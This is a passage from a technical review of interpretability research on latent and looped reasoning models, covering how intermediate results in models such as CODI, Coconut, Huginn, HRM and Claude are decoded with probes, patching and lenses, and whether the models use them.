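Because an overseer will often have no reference trace, Dilgren and Wiegreffe wrote a second algorithm that doesn't need one. It treats the most probable number in each thought as the result of a step and looks for arithmetic that could have produced it. It then changes numbers in the question and checks whether the thought changes as it should if that arithmetic is right.

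In their example, Ali has 22 medals and Izzy has 5 fewer. Ten times their combined total is the number of medals given out. The third thought of the Llama version of CODI decodes to 17, which could be 22 − 5 or, less sensibly, 5 + 22 − 10. Three changes to the question separate the two:

| Change to the question | Number in the third thought | 22 − 5 becomes | 5 + 22 − 10 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
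| 22 to 23 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 5 to 6 | 16 | 16 | 18 |
| 10 to 20 | 17 | 17 | 7 |

The thought follows 22 − 5 each time. In the same way, the algorithm confirmed 22 + 17 = 39 in the fifth thought and 39 × 10 = 390 at the answer.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe ran this on 460 problems in which every number is different and is a single token. For Coconut with GPT-2, the algorithm built and confirmed a full trace for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass one of three tests, 84% when it had to pass two, and 67% when it had to pass all three. The 67% figure is the most meaningful, because the wrong formula in the medal example also passes one test.

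The method worked less well for Coconut with Llama, where the rate was up to 49 points lower than with GPT-2. Switching CODI from GPT-2 to Llama changed the rate by at most 8 points. For Coconut with GPT-2, the rate was up to 62 points lower for wrong answers than for correct ones. A failure to build a trace could therefore be a warning that the answer is wrong, even when nobody knows the right one.

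In the medal example, the second thought already decodes to 39, the sum of 22 and 17, although 17 doesn't appear until the third. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, because changing 22 to 23 changes the second thought to 41, the correct new sum. The algorithm ignored this thought because it couldn't make 39 from the numbers available at that point. Perhaps the model had already computed 17 in its layers without leaving a readable trace, or had calculated 39 as 2 × 22 − 5. Either way, numbers don't necessarily become readable in the order the model computes them.

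These tests are good evidence that a thought represents a result that depends on the right numbers. Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge that the tests don't show that the model uses this result. The tests change the question rather than the thought, and changing 22 to 23 also changes everything else the model computes from the question.

### The same numbers in control models

Aswal and colleagues also applied vocabulary projection to their control models. Even in the control without feedback, they could decode correct intermediate results at the thought positions more often than from CODI's thoughts. A GPT-2 trained only to write out its steps also showed some of CODI's alternating pattern. They found almost nothing in a GPT-2 without such training, so vocabulary projection doesn't produce the right numbers by itself.

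The numbers in the control could still be real intermediate results, because the network can attend to the question at each thought position and calculate 10 × 3 within its layers. The comparison shows that the numbers can appear without feedback between thoughts or CODI's training method, so finding them is not evidence that either produces them.

Aswal and colleagues also tested whether the first thought matches the first step of the written solution, the second thought matches the second step, and so on. Agreement fell sharply at later steps in every model. They conclude that this contradicts an ordered scratchpad, but the test misses solutions whose steps appear in every other thought. In Walt's problem, 24 appears in the first thought and 28 in the third. The results are in the right order, but only 24 counts as a match, because 28 would have to be in the second thought.

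### What happens without the thoughts

Removing all the thoughts had very different effects on the four models that Aswal and colleagues tested:

| GPT-2 model | With thoughts, % correct | Without thoughts, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| CODI | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Control without feedback | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| Coconut with a mixed curriculum | 30.8 | 39.1 |

Coconut clearly depends on its thoughts, but the control without feedback loses only 5 points, even though its thought positions contain more readable results than CODI's. How often one can decode a step from a vector is therefore a poor guide to how much the model depends on that vector.

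The last row looks paradoxical, but this version of Coconut may have gone back to writing out its steps when it had no thoughts. Even the later stages of its training included problems with no thoughts and all the steps in words. This would explain why its 39.1% is close to the 41.9% of a model trained to write out its steps.

CODI still solves a quarter of the problems without its thoughts. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's averaged thoughts hurt another copy of CODI more, lowering its accuracy by 31.5 points instead of 16.2. A thought with the wrong content may reduce accuracy more than a missing thought because the model still uses that content.

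Patching experiments support the same conclusion. Aswal and colleagues ran the models on one problem and inserted all the thoughts from a second problem. In Coconut, CODI and the version with the mixed curriculum, this moved the output strongly towards the second problem's answer, unlike on graph questions. Inserting a single thought had only a small effect in arithmetic, so the relevant information is probably spread over several thoughts.

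*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* reports that setting a single thought to zero changed roughly 10% to 20% of the answers on GSM8K in several models, and sometimes more. Some thoughts mattered much more than others, and models with stronger base networks were less sensitive. The study also measured how changing one thought affects the answer the model would give after each later thought. When a model writes out its steps, most of the influence passes from each step to the next. With latent thoughts, the influence often skips several positions, and in Coconut it tends to go straight from early thoughts to the last.

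Some skipping is expected because Carmen's 30 is not an input to 40, and both go directly into 70. But the written solutions to such problems have the same structure and still show mostly local influence, so that structure alone can't explain the difference. Because the study replaced whole vectors, the influence it measured between thoughts is not the same as dependence between the decoded numbers.

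A model can depend on its thoughts without gaining much accuracy from them. Some of Dilgren and Wiegreffe's models can answer directly, with thoughts or with written steps. Of these, Coconut with GPT-2 scored 22.4% directly, 22.1% with thoughts and 41.3% with written steps, while CODI with GPT-2 scored 27.8%, 33.7% and 37.2%. With Llama, CODI's thoughts lowered accuracy by 2.4 points in Dilgren and Wiegreffe's experiment but raised it by 4.9 points in Cywinski and colleagues'. Much of CODI's large advantage over models that answer directly seems to come from training on written solutions.

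### Are the vectors faithful?

In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) call latent thoughts "faithful, compressed encodings" of reasoning. They studied larger models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and compared the latent thoughts with the vectors a model produces when it writes out the same steps. Applying a linear map to the thoughts raised their cosine similarity to those vectors (a measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction) by 0.61. When they projected the thoughts onto the vocabulary, the top token matched the written step 38% of the time.

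This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Vectors from the same layer of a language model often share a large component, so a map could raise the similarity considerably by always producing something close to the average step. A suitable control would train a second map on thoughts paired with steps from different problems. The unmapped thoughts aren't a suitable control because they haven't been corrected for even the average difference between thought vectors and step vectors.

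Chang and colleagues also intervened on the thoughts, and the results fit poorly with their description:

| Intervention | Answers that changed (%) |
|---|---|
| Remove all thoughts | 10.7 |
| Keep only the first thought | 8.7 |
| Turn an early thought towards one from a solved example | 21.5 |
| Move an early thought in the direction that favours the correct answer | 24.1 |
| Insert all thoughts from another problem | 2.5 |
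| Insert the written steps from another problem | 95.0 |

If the answer depended on the steps in the thoughts, removing all the thoughts should change far more than a tenth of the answers, and thoughts from another problem should mislead the model, as written steps do. Chang and colleagues nevertheless call the transplant a successful transfer of a plan, because 48.3% of the shifts in probability favoured the other problem's answer, compared with 30.0% for written steps. But the average shift was tiny, and 48.3% is no better than chance if a shift can only go towards that answer or away from it.

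The targeted edits show that the answer is sensitive to the vectors. But one of these edits uses the correct answer to calculate which way to change the vector, so it can succeed whether or not the vector contains a step. Editing one thought also changes more answers than removing all the thoughts. Coconut showed a similar pattern on graph questions.

Chang and colleagues used such edits to improve accuracy on word problems by 0.4 to 1.8 points. The gains are small but appear in every model and test they report. This suggests that the thoughts can be improved, but a method can improve a vector without revealing what it represents. The larger models may also do more of the arithmetic in their layers while reading the question, and so rely less on their thoughts than GPT-2 does.

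### From a readable number to one the model uses

When these models answer a short problem correctly, one can usually decode the intermediate results from their thoughts. In the GPT-2 versions of Coconut and CODI, the answers also depend on the thoughts as a group. But they may not depend on the specific intermediate results one can decode, since the last thoughts may also contain the answer itself.

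Cywinski and colleagues come closest to closing this gap. They located the two intermediate results in the third and fifth thoughts, then used activation patching, which according to Dilgren and Wiegreffe confirmed that the model needs these results. The evidence comes from one small model and problems with exactly three steps.

Carmen's problem suggests a more specific test. An experimenter could replace the thought that decodes to 40 with one that decodes to 45, taken from a problem in which someone spends 15 minutes on each of 3 tasks. If the model adds the number in the thought to 30, it should now answer 75. That answer is wrong for both problems, so the model could not get it by copying the other problem's answer, nor could it get it by multiplying Carmen's numbers. Repeating this with many pairs of problems would show how often the model uses the decoded number. Such pairs are hard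 to construct from word problems because these can be solved in several ways, whereas each modular arithmetic problem on which Liang and Pan tested CODI has only one valid sequence of steps.

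## CODI on chains of modular arithmetic

Liang and Pan gave CODI lists of whole numbers from 1 to 49. The first number is the starting value, and every later number is a multiplier:

s₁ = x₁

sₜ = sₜ₋₁ · xₜ + 1 (mod 50)

"Mod 50" means keeping only the remainder after division by 50. For the list 7, 12, 9, the first step is 7 × 12 + 1 = 85, which leaves 35. The second is 35 × 9 + 1 = 316, which leaves 16, the answer. The intermediate conclusion, 35, appears in neither the list nor the answer. A network could reach 16 without computing 35 by multiplying everything out (7 × 12 × 9 + 9 + 1 = 766, which also leaves 16), so finding 35 in the vectors would be evidence about how it reached the answer.

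*Iteration Head* (Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues, 2024) introduced this kind of task, with modulus 11, to study written reasoning. A two-layer transformer can solve it by writing down every value. Attention retrieves the next multiplier, and the network combines it with the value it has just written, so each pass needs only one multiplication. CODI's teacher also writes out the values, but its student must reach the answer through six latent thoughts. Liang and Pan's CODI is much smaller than the GPT-2 version, with three layers of two attention heads each.

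### Where the network uses the middle value

On two-step problems, the middle value is readable in all six thoughts. Vocabulary projection gives it an average probability of 0.36 to 0.71, depending on the thought, compared with 0.02 for guessing. A linear probe identifies it almost perfectly.

The answer also depends on this part of the computation. When Liang and Pan prevented the answer position from attending to the thoughts and the markers before and after them, accuracy fell to 3.8% on problems the model had previously got right.

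To find out which positions matter, they doubled the first multiplier, so that 7, 12, 9 would become 7, 24, 9. They then patched in vectors from the original run one position at a time. In a separate test, they let the answer position read only one of the thoughts or markers. The table shows how much accuracy each test preserved or restored.

| Position | Restored by patching this position (%) | Accuracy with only this position readable (%) |
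|---|---|---|
| Start marker | Up to 100 | 4.9 |
| Thought 1 | About 80 | 87 |
| Thought 2 | About 70 | 97 |
| Thought 3 | 0 | 94 |
| Thought 4 | 0 | 80 |
| Thought 5 | 0 | 47 |
| Thought 6 | 0 | 28 |

The patching results show that a value can be decodable from a thought even when the model does not use it there. A probe can read 35 from the sixth thought about as well as from the first, but patching the correct vector into the sixth thought does not improve the answer.

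The network still uses some thoughts after the second, since the third alone can supply nearly all the information that the answer needs. Most likely, several thoughts hold copies of the middle value, so when only the third is corrected, the answer position still reads the wrong value from the others. Correcting an early thought works better because later thoughts are computed from it and so inherit the correction. The sixth thought is the clearest case of a readable value that the network makes little use of, since it supports only 28% accuracy even when nothing contradicts it.

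Ding, Huang and Yang (2026), in *SCIT*, found strong evidence of such joint use in a GPT-2 version of CODI. In one of their problems, Alice has 7 red and 8 blue balls and gives away 2 red ones, which leaves 5 red balls and 13 in total. If the thoughts instead carried a red count of 11 from another problem, the answer should be 19. Ding and colleagues replaced the stored values that attention reads from the latent positions with those from the other problem. Doing this at the last position alone produced the expected new answer in 20% of cases, while doing it at the last three or more did so in 98% to 100%, so testing one thought at a time would have missed most of the effect.

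At the start marker, the middle value becomes readable after the second layer, and patching the vector at that point restores all the lost accuracy. CODI therefore seems to finish the multiplication that gives 35 before the first latent thought exists. But the answer position can't get the value directly from the marker, as the 4.9% in the table shows. On two-step problems, the thoughts mainly pass on a result that the network computed while reading the list.

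### A separate route for the last multiplier

The last multiplier, 9 in the example, bypasses the thoughts. Several attention heads at the answer position attend strongly to it, and a probe can decode it at that position with about 85% accuracy, but can decode little of it from the thoughts. When Liang and Pan corrupted the last multiplier, patching the answer position after the second layer reversed all of the damage, while patching the thoughts reversed none. The network apparently does the second multiplication, 35 times 9, at the answer position.

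This settles a doubt left by the word problems, where a thought might influence the answer because it already contains the answer. If the thoughts contained 16, inserting them into a run with the wrong last multiplier should sometimes restore 16, but it never did.

Liang and Pan also swapped vectors between problems that share their last multiplier but have different middle values. Swaps at the start marker produced the other problem's answer in 90% of cases, and swaps at the first and second thoughts did so in 80% and 72%. Swaps at the third thought affected about half the answers. At the fifth, swaps produced the other problem's answer in only 0.5% of cases.

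These swaps don't quite prove that the network uses 35 itself, because a vector that stored 7 and 12 separately could have the same effect. That is less likely, since the answer position would then have to do both multiplications. A more direct test would swap in the vector from the list 17, 2, 9, which also has the middle value 35 (17 × 2 + 1). If the network uses 35, the answer should stay at 16. Using a source with a different last multiplier would test whether the value can be reused in another calculation. Ding and colleagues found that sources matching only part of the required calculation worked less well in their model, and they doubt that the model keeps the intermediate result in a reusable slot.

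### Longer chains

Three-step problems have two intermediate values. In most of the models Liang and Pan trained, the first becomes readable early in the thoughts and the second near the end marker, the order expected from step-by-step reasoning. In some models, only the second is readable.

In chains of four or more steps, usually only the last intermediate value can be read, and sometimes the last two. In a seven-step problem, for example, s₆ appears in the earlier thoughts and s₇ in the later ones, but s₂ to s₅ don't appear in any. The same pattern holds for chains of 31 steps. The last multiplier still affects the answer directly.

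On 31-step problems, models with anywhere from 1 to 20 thoughts showed much the same pattern, as did models with two to seven layers, so having only six thoughts does not seem to explain why the record is so short. Training on written values did matter. The last value remained readable when Liang and Pan stopped matching the student's vectors to the teacher's, but it was no longer reliably readable when they also stopped training the teacher to write out the values.

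In a three-layer network trained without thoughts or written values, every intermediate value of a five-step problem was readable, each at the position of the next number in the list. A five-layer network trained the same way showed almost no trace of them. Attention moves information between positions only once per layer, so three layers can't pass a running value along five times. The smaller network must therefore have computed at least some of these values in another way, even though the full sequence looks like step-by-step reasoning.

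### When different histories merge

Liang and Pan explain the missing values by what multiplication does to earlier information. Suppose the next multiplier is 10:

| Current value | Next value, modulus 50 | Next value, modulus 41 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31 | 31 |
| 8 | 31 | 40 |
| 13 | 31 | 8 |
| 18 | 31 | 17 |

With modulus 50, all four values lead to 31, so whatever made them differ no longer affects the answer. With modulus 41, they stay distinct. In general, if d is the greatest common divisor of the multiplier and the modulus, multiplication takes exactly d values to each possible result. A prime modulus shares no factor greater than 1 with any smaller multiplier, so different values always give different results and every earlier number can still affect the answer.

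Twenty-nine of the 49 possible multipliers modulo 50 map some different values to the same result. The chance that none of the last three multipliers does this is (20/49)³, or about 7%. A network can therefore often do well by summarizing the early numbers roughly and handling the last few exactly.

Merging helps more on long chains than on short ones. The starting value does not affect the result once the product of the multipliers is a multiple of 50. For random lists, this happens in about 99% of 31-step problems but only 18% of four-step problems. The change that Liang and Pan saw at four steps must therefore have other causes as well. They say that the point of change depends on how hard the task is relative to the model and its training.

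The comparison covers ten moduli and uses models trained on lists of up to 32 numbers. The table's average information loss measures how much multiplying by a random number merges different values. Merging d values into one loses log₂ d bits, so merging two loses 1 bit.

| Modulus | Average loss per step (bits) | CODI, % correct | No thoughts or written steps, % correct | Written steps, % correct |
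|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 (prime) | 0 | 8.7 | 5.4 | 100 |
| 43 (prime) | 0 | 8.6 | 5.3 | 28.7 |
| 47 (prime) | 0 | 8.3 | 2.1 | 90.9 |
| 49 | 0.35 | 20.0 | 8.5 | 100 |
| 46 | 0.59 | 16.7 | 5.9 | 93.6 |
| 44 | 0.96 | 34.2 | 18.4 | 97.3 |
| 50 | 0.96 | 44.0 | 25.8 | 100 |
| 45 | 1.07 | 67.1 | 39.9 | 100 |
| 42 | 1.33 | 66.4 | 35.7 | 100 |
| 48 | 1.38 | 91.1 | 45.6 | 100 |

CODI's accuracy rises almost in step with the average loss. This supports the theory better than the contrast between prime and composite moduli, which does not explain why 46 and 49 are so much harder than 48. But accuracy follows nearly the same order in the network without thoughts, so compressibility seems to make the task easier in general. Some of the gain may also come from guessing among fewer possible answers. For example, if the last multiplier is 10 and the modulus is 50, the answer can only be 1, 11, 21, 31 or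 41.

With modulus 41, the last intermediate value is no longer readable in the thoughts, even in two-step problems. The model probably never learned to compute it, so its absence is not evidence of hidden reasoning. If every list length from 1 to 32 counts equally, a model that can do one multiplication and guesses at everything longer would score 8.5%, 8.4% and 8.2% for the three primes, and CODI's scores are nearly identical to these.

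### The same pattern without arithmetic

To check that the effect isn't specific to multiplication, Liang and Pan replaced the multipliers with eight fixed functions on 50 states. Each function is a table that assigns a next state to every current state. Some functions keep all 50 states distinct, while others map them to a smaller set. By changing the proportion of each kind, Liang and Pan could control how much merging occurs.

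| Length of chain | All functions merge states | Some functions merge states | No function merges states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 steps | All intermediate states readable | All readable | All readable |
| 5 steps | All readable | Only late states readable | Breaks down |
| 7 and 9 steps | Only the last readable | Only the last readable | Last no longer readable |

At five steps, the number of thoughts and the chain length are the same in every column, so the difference comes from the functions. Patching also gave results similar to the earlier ones. On two-step problems, the thoughts carried the intermediate state, and the last function went directly to the answer position.

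The top row complicates the theory, because CODI handled four steps there without any merging but failed at two steps with modulus 41. This may be partly because it had only eight functions to learn, compared with 40 multipliers for modulus 41. Merging clearly helps on longer chains, but CODI can solve short ones without it if the individual steps are easy enough.

### How far the results carry

A network can sometimes avoid working through every step even when histories stay distinct. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) describes chains of operations that never merge states but that a transformer can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the chain is. This is possible when the operations form a solvable group, and the steps in Liang and Pan's task with a prime modulus belong to such a group. A shortcut therefore exists in principle, but it may need more than three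 layers, and training may not find it.

The exact mechanism may also vary between models trained in the same way. Ding and colleagues trained three new CODI models that solved their word problems accurately, but none reproduced the original model's mechanism. Replacing everything that attention could read from both the question and the thoughts gave the expected new answer in 87% to 91% of cases, but replacing only the part from the thoughts did so in 21% to 43%. In several latent reasoning models with 8 billion parameters, replacing the part from the question worked almost every time, while replacing the part from the thoughts never did. Knowing which positions carry a step in a three-layer model may therefore help little in finding that step in a larger one.

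Liang and Pan tested only CODI, which gives its student no target for individual thoughts. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) describes a method that supervises the intermediate states. In one task, a model trained this way tracks a single bit through a series of flips, in which the two possible histories never merge. After training on short series, it generalised to series of up to 100 updates better than a model that wrote out its steps. Tracking one bit is much easier than tracking 41 values, but the result suggests that CODI's difficulty with incompressible chains may come partly from how it learns.

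## Models that reason by repeating the same layers

Coconut and CODI get extra computation by adding vectors after the question, each at a new position. A looped transformer instead sends its existing vectors through the same layers again. If one pass turned "Bob is big" into "Bob is rough", the next could turn "Bob is rough" into "Bob is green". The survey *Looped Transformers* (2026) describes a way to build a loop that reproduces the result of any given number of written steps. Training may produce something quite different, though, such as a network that computes a rough version of the whole answer and then improves it.

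### What repeats and what carries over

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, describe Huginn, a looped language model with 3.5 billion parameters. Two layers first turn the text into embeddings e. A block of four layers, R, then updates a state s, which has one vector per token and starts out random:

sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁)

After the last pass, two final layers (the coda) turn the state into a prediction of the next token. With 32 passes, the text goes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, although the model has only eight different ones.

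The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), introduced in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025), has only 27 million parameters and solves puzzles on a grid, such as Sudokus and mazes. It carries over two states, each with a vector for every cell of the grid x:

z_L ← f_L(z_L + z_H + x), twice

z_H ← f_H(z_L + z_H), once

HRM runs this cycle twice per segment, for up to 16 segments. An output layer reads a digit for every cell from z_H.

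*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) derives the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) from HRM and replaces HRM's two networks with a single two-layer network. TRM solved 87.4% of the puzzles in a set of very hard Sudokus, compared with 55.0% for HRM. Jolicoeur-Martineau interprets z_H as the current solution and z_L as something like a chain of thought, because the output layer can turn z_H, but not z_L, into a sensible grid.

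Coconut and CODI learn from written solutions, which researchers can use as reference traces for the latent thoughts. Huginn learns to predict ordinary text, and no written step corresponds to a particular pass. HRM and TRM train without solution steps. After every segment, their training compares the output with the complete solution, which rewards a good guess at the whole grid rather than one correct deduction. A loop also overwrites its state, whereas later latent thoughts can still attend to earlier ones.

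### Huginn through two lenses

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, asked Huginn questions such as (9 + 8) × 2 and looked for intermediate results in its vectors. They told it to answer immediately and gave it 16 passes, and it got 19% of 2,000 questions right. They read the vectors with vocabulary projection and with a "coda lens", which sends a vector through the coda before projecting it. The table shows some of the most probable tokens for two vectors under both methods.

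| Vector | Vocabulary projection | Coda lens |
|---|---|---|
| After the block's first layer | 5, 3, 1, "answer" | "answer", "clarification" |
| After the block's last layer | "unity", "friendships", "impulse" | 6, 5, 1, 7, 2 |

The same jump in readability recurs in every pass. Lu and colleagues suggest that the last layer's output differs because it has to work as input to both the coda and the first layer of the next pass. Someone who used only one lens on one layer could easily conclude that Huginn wasn't representing numbers.

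To look for steps, Lu and colleagues chose the most readable layer for each lens and 67 questions that Huginn had answered correctly. In 2 × 3 + 1, the intermediate result is 6 and the answer is 7. If Huginn worked step by step, 6 should move up the ranking of probable tokens first, and 7 should follow in a later pass. Instead, the intermediate result and the answer both rose quickly in the early passes, with the answer ahead. Around the sixth pass, the intermediate result moved ahead of the answer in most examples. The researchers think this might mean that the model re-evaluates its answer.

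Even the rise of 6 is hard to interpret, because the comparison token was the word "the". Any digit would probably rank above "the" when the question calls for a number, so an unrelated digit would have been a better control. The 67 questions are also so easy that Huginn may know some of the answers without calculating. Lu and colleagues did not use activation patching, and they acknowledge that they could have missed subtler steps.

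However, extra passes barely improved accuracy on harder problems. On the GSM8K word problems, Huginn's accuracy without written steps rose from 3.1% with 4 passes to 4.9% with 32, and was no higher with 256. With written steps, accuracy was at least 24.9%.

### One hop per pass

In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) trained small looped transformers on a task with a known intermediate conclusion at every step. The prompt lists the links of a ring of 16 nodes in random order, and the network has to follow them for a given number of hops. If the links include 3→11, 11→6, 6→2 and 2→9, four hops from 3 lead to 9. All the networks below apply 32 layers in total but divide them differently. A linear probe showed when each node on an eight-hop route became readable.

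| Layers in the block | Passes | Progress along the route |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | About one hop per pass in two of three networks, finished by pass 12 |
| 4 | 8 | About one hop per pass, with a slow first hop and two hops in one later pass |
| 8 | 4 | Several hops per pass |

The number of hops per pass therefore depends on how many passes the network has. In *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found a similar rule for networks that combine a list of elements in order. The number of list positions these networks solved per pass was roughly the length of the training lists divided by the number of training passes. A network trained on 32-element lists with 8 passes would therefore solve about 4 positions per pass.

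An ordinary network with 32 different layers could also learn the ring task, but only at a lower learning rate or with extra training signals in its middle layers. At the lower rate, the nodes on a four-hop route all became readable between layers 26 and 30. Repeating layers seems to encourage steps that are spread out and easier to find.

Sesodia and colleagues tested whether the network uses its state by replacing it partway through with the state from a question about the same ring but a different starting node. In two of three networks with four-layer blocks, a swap after the second pass or later always changed the answer to the other question's answer. The inserted state might already have contained that answer, so they also inserted states from a different ring. If the state encodes only the current node, such as node 6, the network should continue from node 6 along the links in its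 own prompt. Only one of five networks did so, and none of those with two-layer blocks. The current node can be read from the state in most of these networks, but there is much less evidence that they store it in a form they can reuse with other links.

The pace can even vary within one network. In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) trained a network with eight passes on eight-hop walks, and it advanced one node per pass on some walks and two on others. In another network, they froze the layers and learned linear maps, each of which adjusts the state before one extra pass. With one map, that pass advanced one node in 99.6% of cases, and with another it advanced two nodes in 98.2%. So the same layers can carry out different steps, depending on the state they receive.

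Wu and colleagues also found how a pass selects the link it follows. Suppose one run is at node C, and its prompt says C→D. A second run is at node A, but its prompt says C→E. Inserting the first run's attention weights into the second should make it look up C in its own prompt and answer E, which it did in 77.8% of cases. Inserting the first run's attention output instead should carry over D, which it did in 80.9%. The experiment also worked in Ouro-2.6B, a looped language model, after light training on a similar task (71.1% and 93.8%). In these cases, the attention weights identify the fact behind a step, and replacing them changes the network's answer.

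### Why a settled vector need not contain steps

If the vectors stop changing from one pass to the next, the loop has reached a fixed point, where s = R(e, s). Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, tested four language models on word problems. The vectors settled quickly in Huginn and two other models, while those in a smaller version of Ouro kept drifting. Each layer of the block settled at its own vector, so further passes repeated the same cycle of vectors and added no new steps. These differences between layers fit the jumps in readability that Lu and colleagues saw.

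A network that settles at a fixed point didn't necessarily get there through inference steps. In the puzzle where Bob is big and round, forward chaining infers "rough", then "green", and reaches a fixed point when it has nothing left to add. Repeatedly halving a number and adding 3 also leads to a fixed point. Starting from 0, this gives 3, 4.5, 5.25 and so on, approaching 6. These numbers are increasingly good approximations of the answer, but none is an intermediate conclusion.

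Even if the model reasons in steps, its final vector may not record them. Suppose a Sudoku row lacks only 4 and 7, in cells A and B. One solver sees a 7 in A's column, so A must be 4 and B must be 7. Another sees a 4 in B's column and fills in B first, with 7. A third tries 7 in A and 4 in B, notices the conflict and swaps them. All three end up with the same grid. Geiping and colleagues designed Huginn to reach the same final state from any random starting state. If it does, that state can't show which route the model took, so any steps have to be found in the earlier passes.

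Models don't need to settle to a fixed point to give good answers either. The results got worse when Jolicoeur-Martineau replaced TRM's repeated updates with a procedure that searches for one.

### Stuck for a while, then suddenly right

Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, tracked HRM's error on hard Sudokus. On a single puzzle, the error typically drops to a moderate level, stays there for many segments and then suddenly falls to zero. This sudden fall happens at different times for different puzzles, so the error averaged over many puzzles falls smoothly from segment to segment, which looks like gradual refinement.

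On some puzzles, HRM settled at a fixed point whose grid was wrong. In one example with both a right and a wrong fixed point, the state moved towards whichever was closer. Ren and Liu conclude that HRM guesses rather than reasons. They also raised its accuracy from 55.0% to 73.2% by relabelling the digits of each puzzle in nine ways and taking a majority vote. Adding easier training puzzles and votes from several stages of training raised it to 96.9%.

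HRM sometimes failed on a Sudoku with a single empty cell, which any general method for applying the rules would fill at once. Adding partly solved puzzles to the training data fixed the problem, so this result may not apply to other models of this kind.

The sudden drop is weaker evidence of guessing, because a solver that reasons could also be stuck for a long time and then finish abruptly. A hard Sudoku can depend on one difficult cell. Once that cell is solved, the rest is easy, and the 24 layers HRM applies in each segment might be enough to make many easy deductions. Voting doesn't settle the question either, since it also helps language models that write out their reasoning.

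TRM shows a similar jump. In *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran it for 512 steps instead of the usual 16 on 1,000 hard Sudokus. One version failed on 408 puzzles after 16 steps but solved 283 of them later, half of these by step 62. On these late successes, z_H typically changed by 24% of its length in the step before the solution and by 88% in the step that produced it, then largely settled. On the puzzles TRM never solved, the state kept moving, so most of these failures don't look like the wrong fixed points that Ren and Liu found in HRM.

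Later solvers have scored higher. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) lists one that reaches 99.90% on the same Sudokus. It works by repeatedly removing noise from its output, which is closer to refining a guess than to making one deduction at a time.

### Conflicts that a probe can find

A network that refines a guess might still reason about what is wrong with the guess. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) say HRM performs "constraint-aware iterative refinement". When they removed the state z_H in every segment, the share of correct Sudoku cells fell by 19.3 percentage points. When they inserted z_H from another puzzle, the output shifted towards that puzzle. HRM evidently uses z_H, and the content of z_H is specific to the puzzle.

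The evidence that HRM uses information about constraints is much weaker. A linear probe on z_H classified whether a cell broke the rule for its row, column or box with about 88% accuracy. This figure is hard to judge without knowing how many cells were in conflict, since always answering "no conflict" might also score well. Removing the probe's direction did no more harm than removing a random one. The same information may also have been present in other directions, which is why Elazar and colleagues kept removing directions until no linear probe worked. HRM is not yet known to use this information, so "constraint-aware" describes only what a probe can read from its state.

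In mazes, HRM finds most of the route in its first update. The shortest routes in these mazes are more than 110 cells long, so HRM can't be tracing them one cell per segment. Probes predicted whether the route was valid about equally well from z_H (95.7%) and z_L (92.1%), but they didn't show that the two vectors affect the route differently. Inserting z_L from another maze at the fifth segment or later made 43% to 56% of valid routes invalid, while inserting z_H had little effect until the last segment.

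Sudoku would allow a more direct test for steps, because an ordinary solving program can supply the reference trace. One could choose a puzzle in which cell B can be deduced only after cell A, and wait until HRM's output has the right digit in A but not yet in B. If HRM deduces B from A, replacing A's vectors with ones that stand for a wrong digit should lead it to put the digit in B that follows from the mistake. If it instead corrects A immediately or rearranges the whole grid, it is probably not making that deduction.

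## Unspoken intermediate conclusions in Claude

To complete the sentence "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a reader has to know that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. Researchers call this a two-hop question, and "Texas" is its intermediate conclusion. The small transformers that answered questions about Barack's wife learned from data made for the purpose, but a large language model learns from ordinary text, where Dallas and Austin may occur together often enough for it to link them directly.

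In 2024, Yang and others asked whether large language models answer such questions in steps without writing the steps down, and Biran and others studied the limits of this ability in *Hopping Too Late*. Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, cite both papers as using decoded words to argue that models resolve these questions internally. They also describe a 2025 finding by Lindsey and others at Anthropic that Claude 3.5 Haiku reaches "Austin" through an internal representation of "Texas". When the researchers replaced that representation with one for "California", the model answered "Sacramento".

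In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) extended this kind of test to 50 two-hop questions and three newer Claude models. They used a new method, the Jacobian lens, both to find intermediate conclusions and to replace them.

### What the Jacobian lens measures

Vocabulary projection sends an early vector straight to the output layer, as if the layers in between would leave it unchanged. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, first estimates what those layers would do to it. Suppose one changes a single entry of a vector at layer ℓ by a tiny amount and lets the network continue. The final layer's vectors then change slightly too, at the same position and at later ones, because attention carries information forward. The Jacobian is a matrix that lists how much each final entry changes per unit of change in each early entry.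 Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over positions and 1,000 text passages:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], for t′ ≥ t

Here t is the position of the change and t′ the position of its effect. The lens multiplies a vector h by this average and then applies the output layer as usual:

p = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

If J_ℓ left every vector unchanged, the J-lens would be the same as vocabulary projection. To see how they can differ, suppose the output layer scores "web" by a vector's first entry and "spider" by its second, and a vector h from an early layer is (4, 1). Vocabulary projection ranks "web" first. But if the later layers on average swap the two entries, J_ℓ h is (1, 4), and the J-lens ranks "spider" first.

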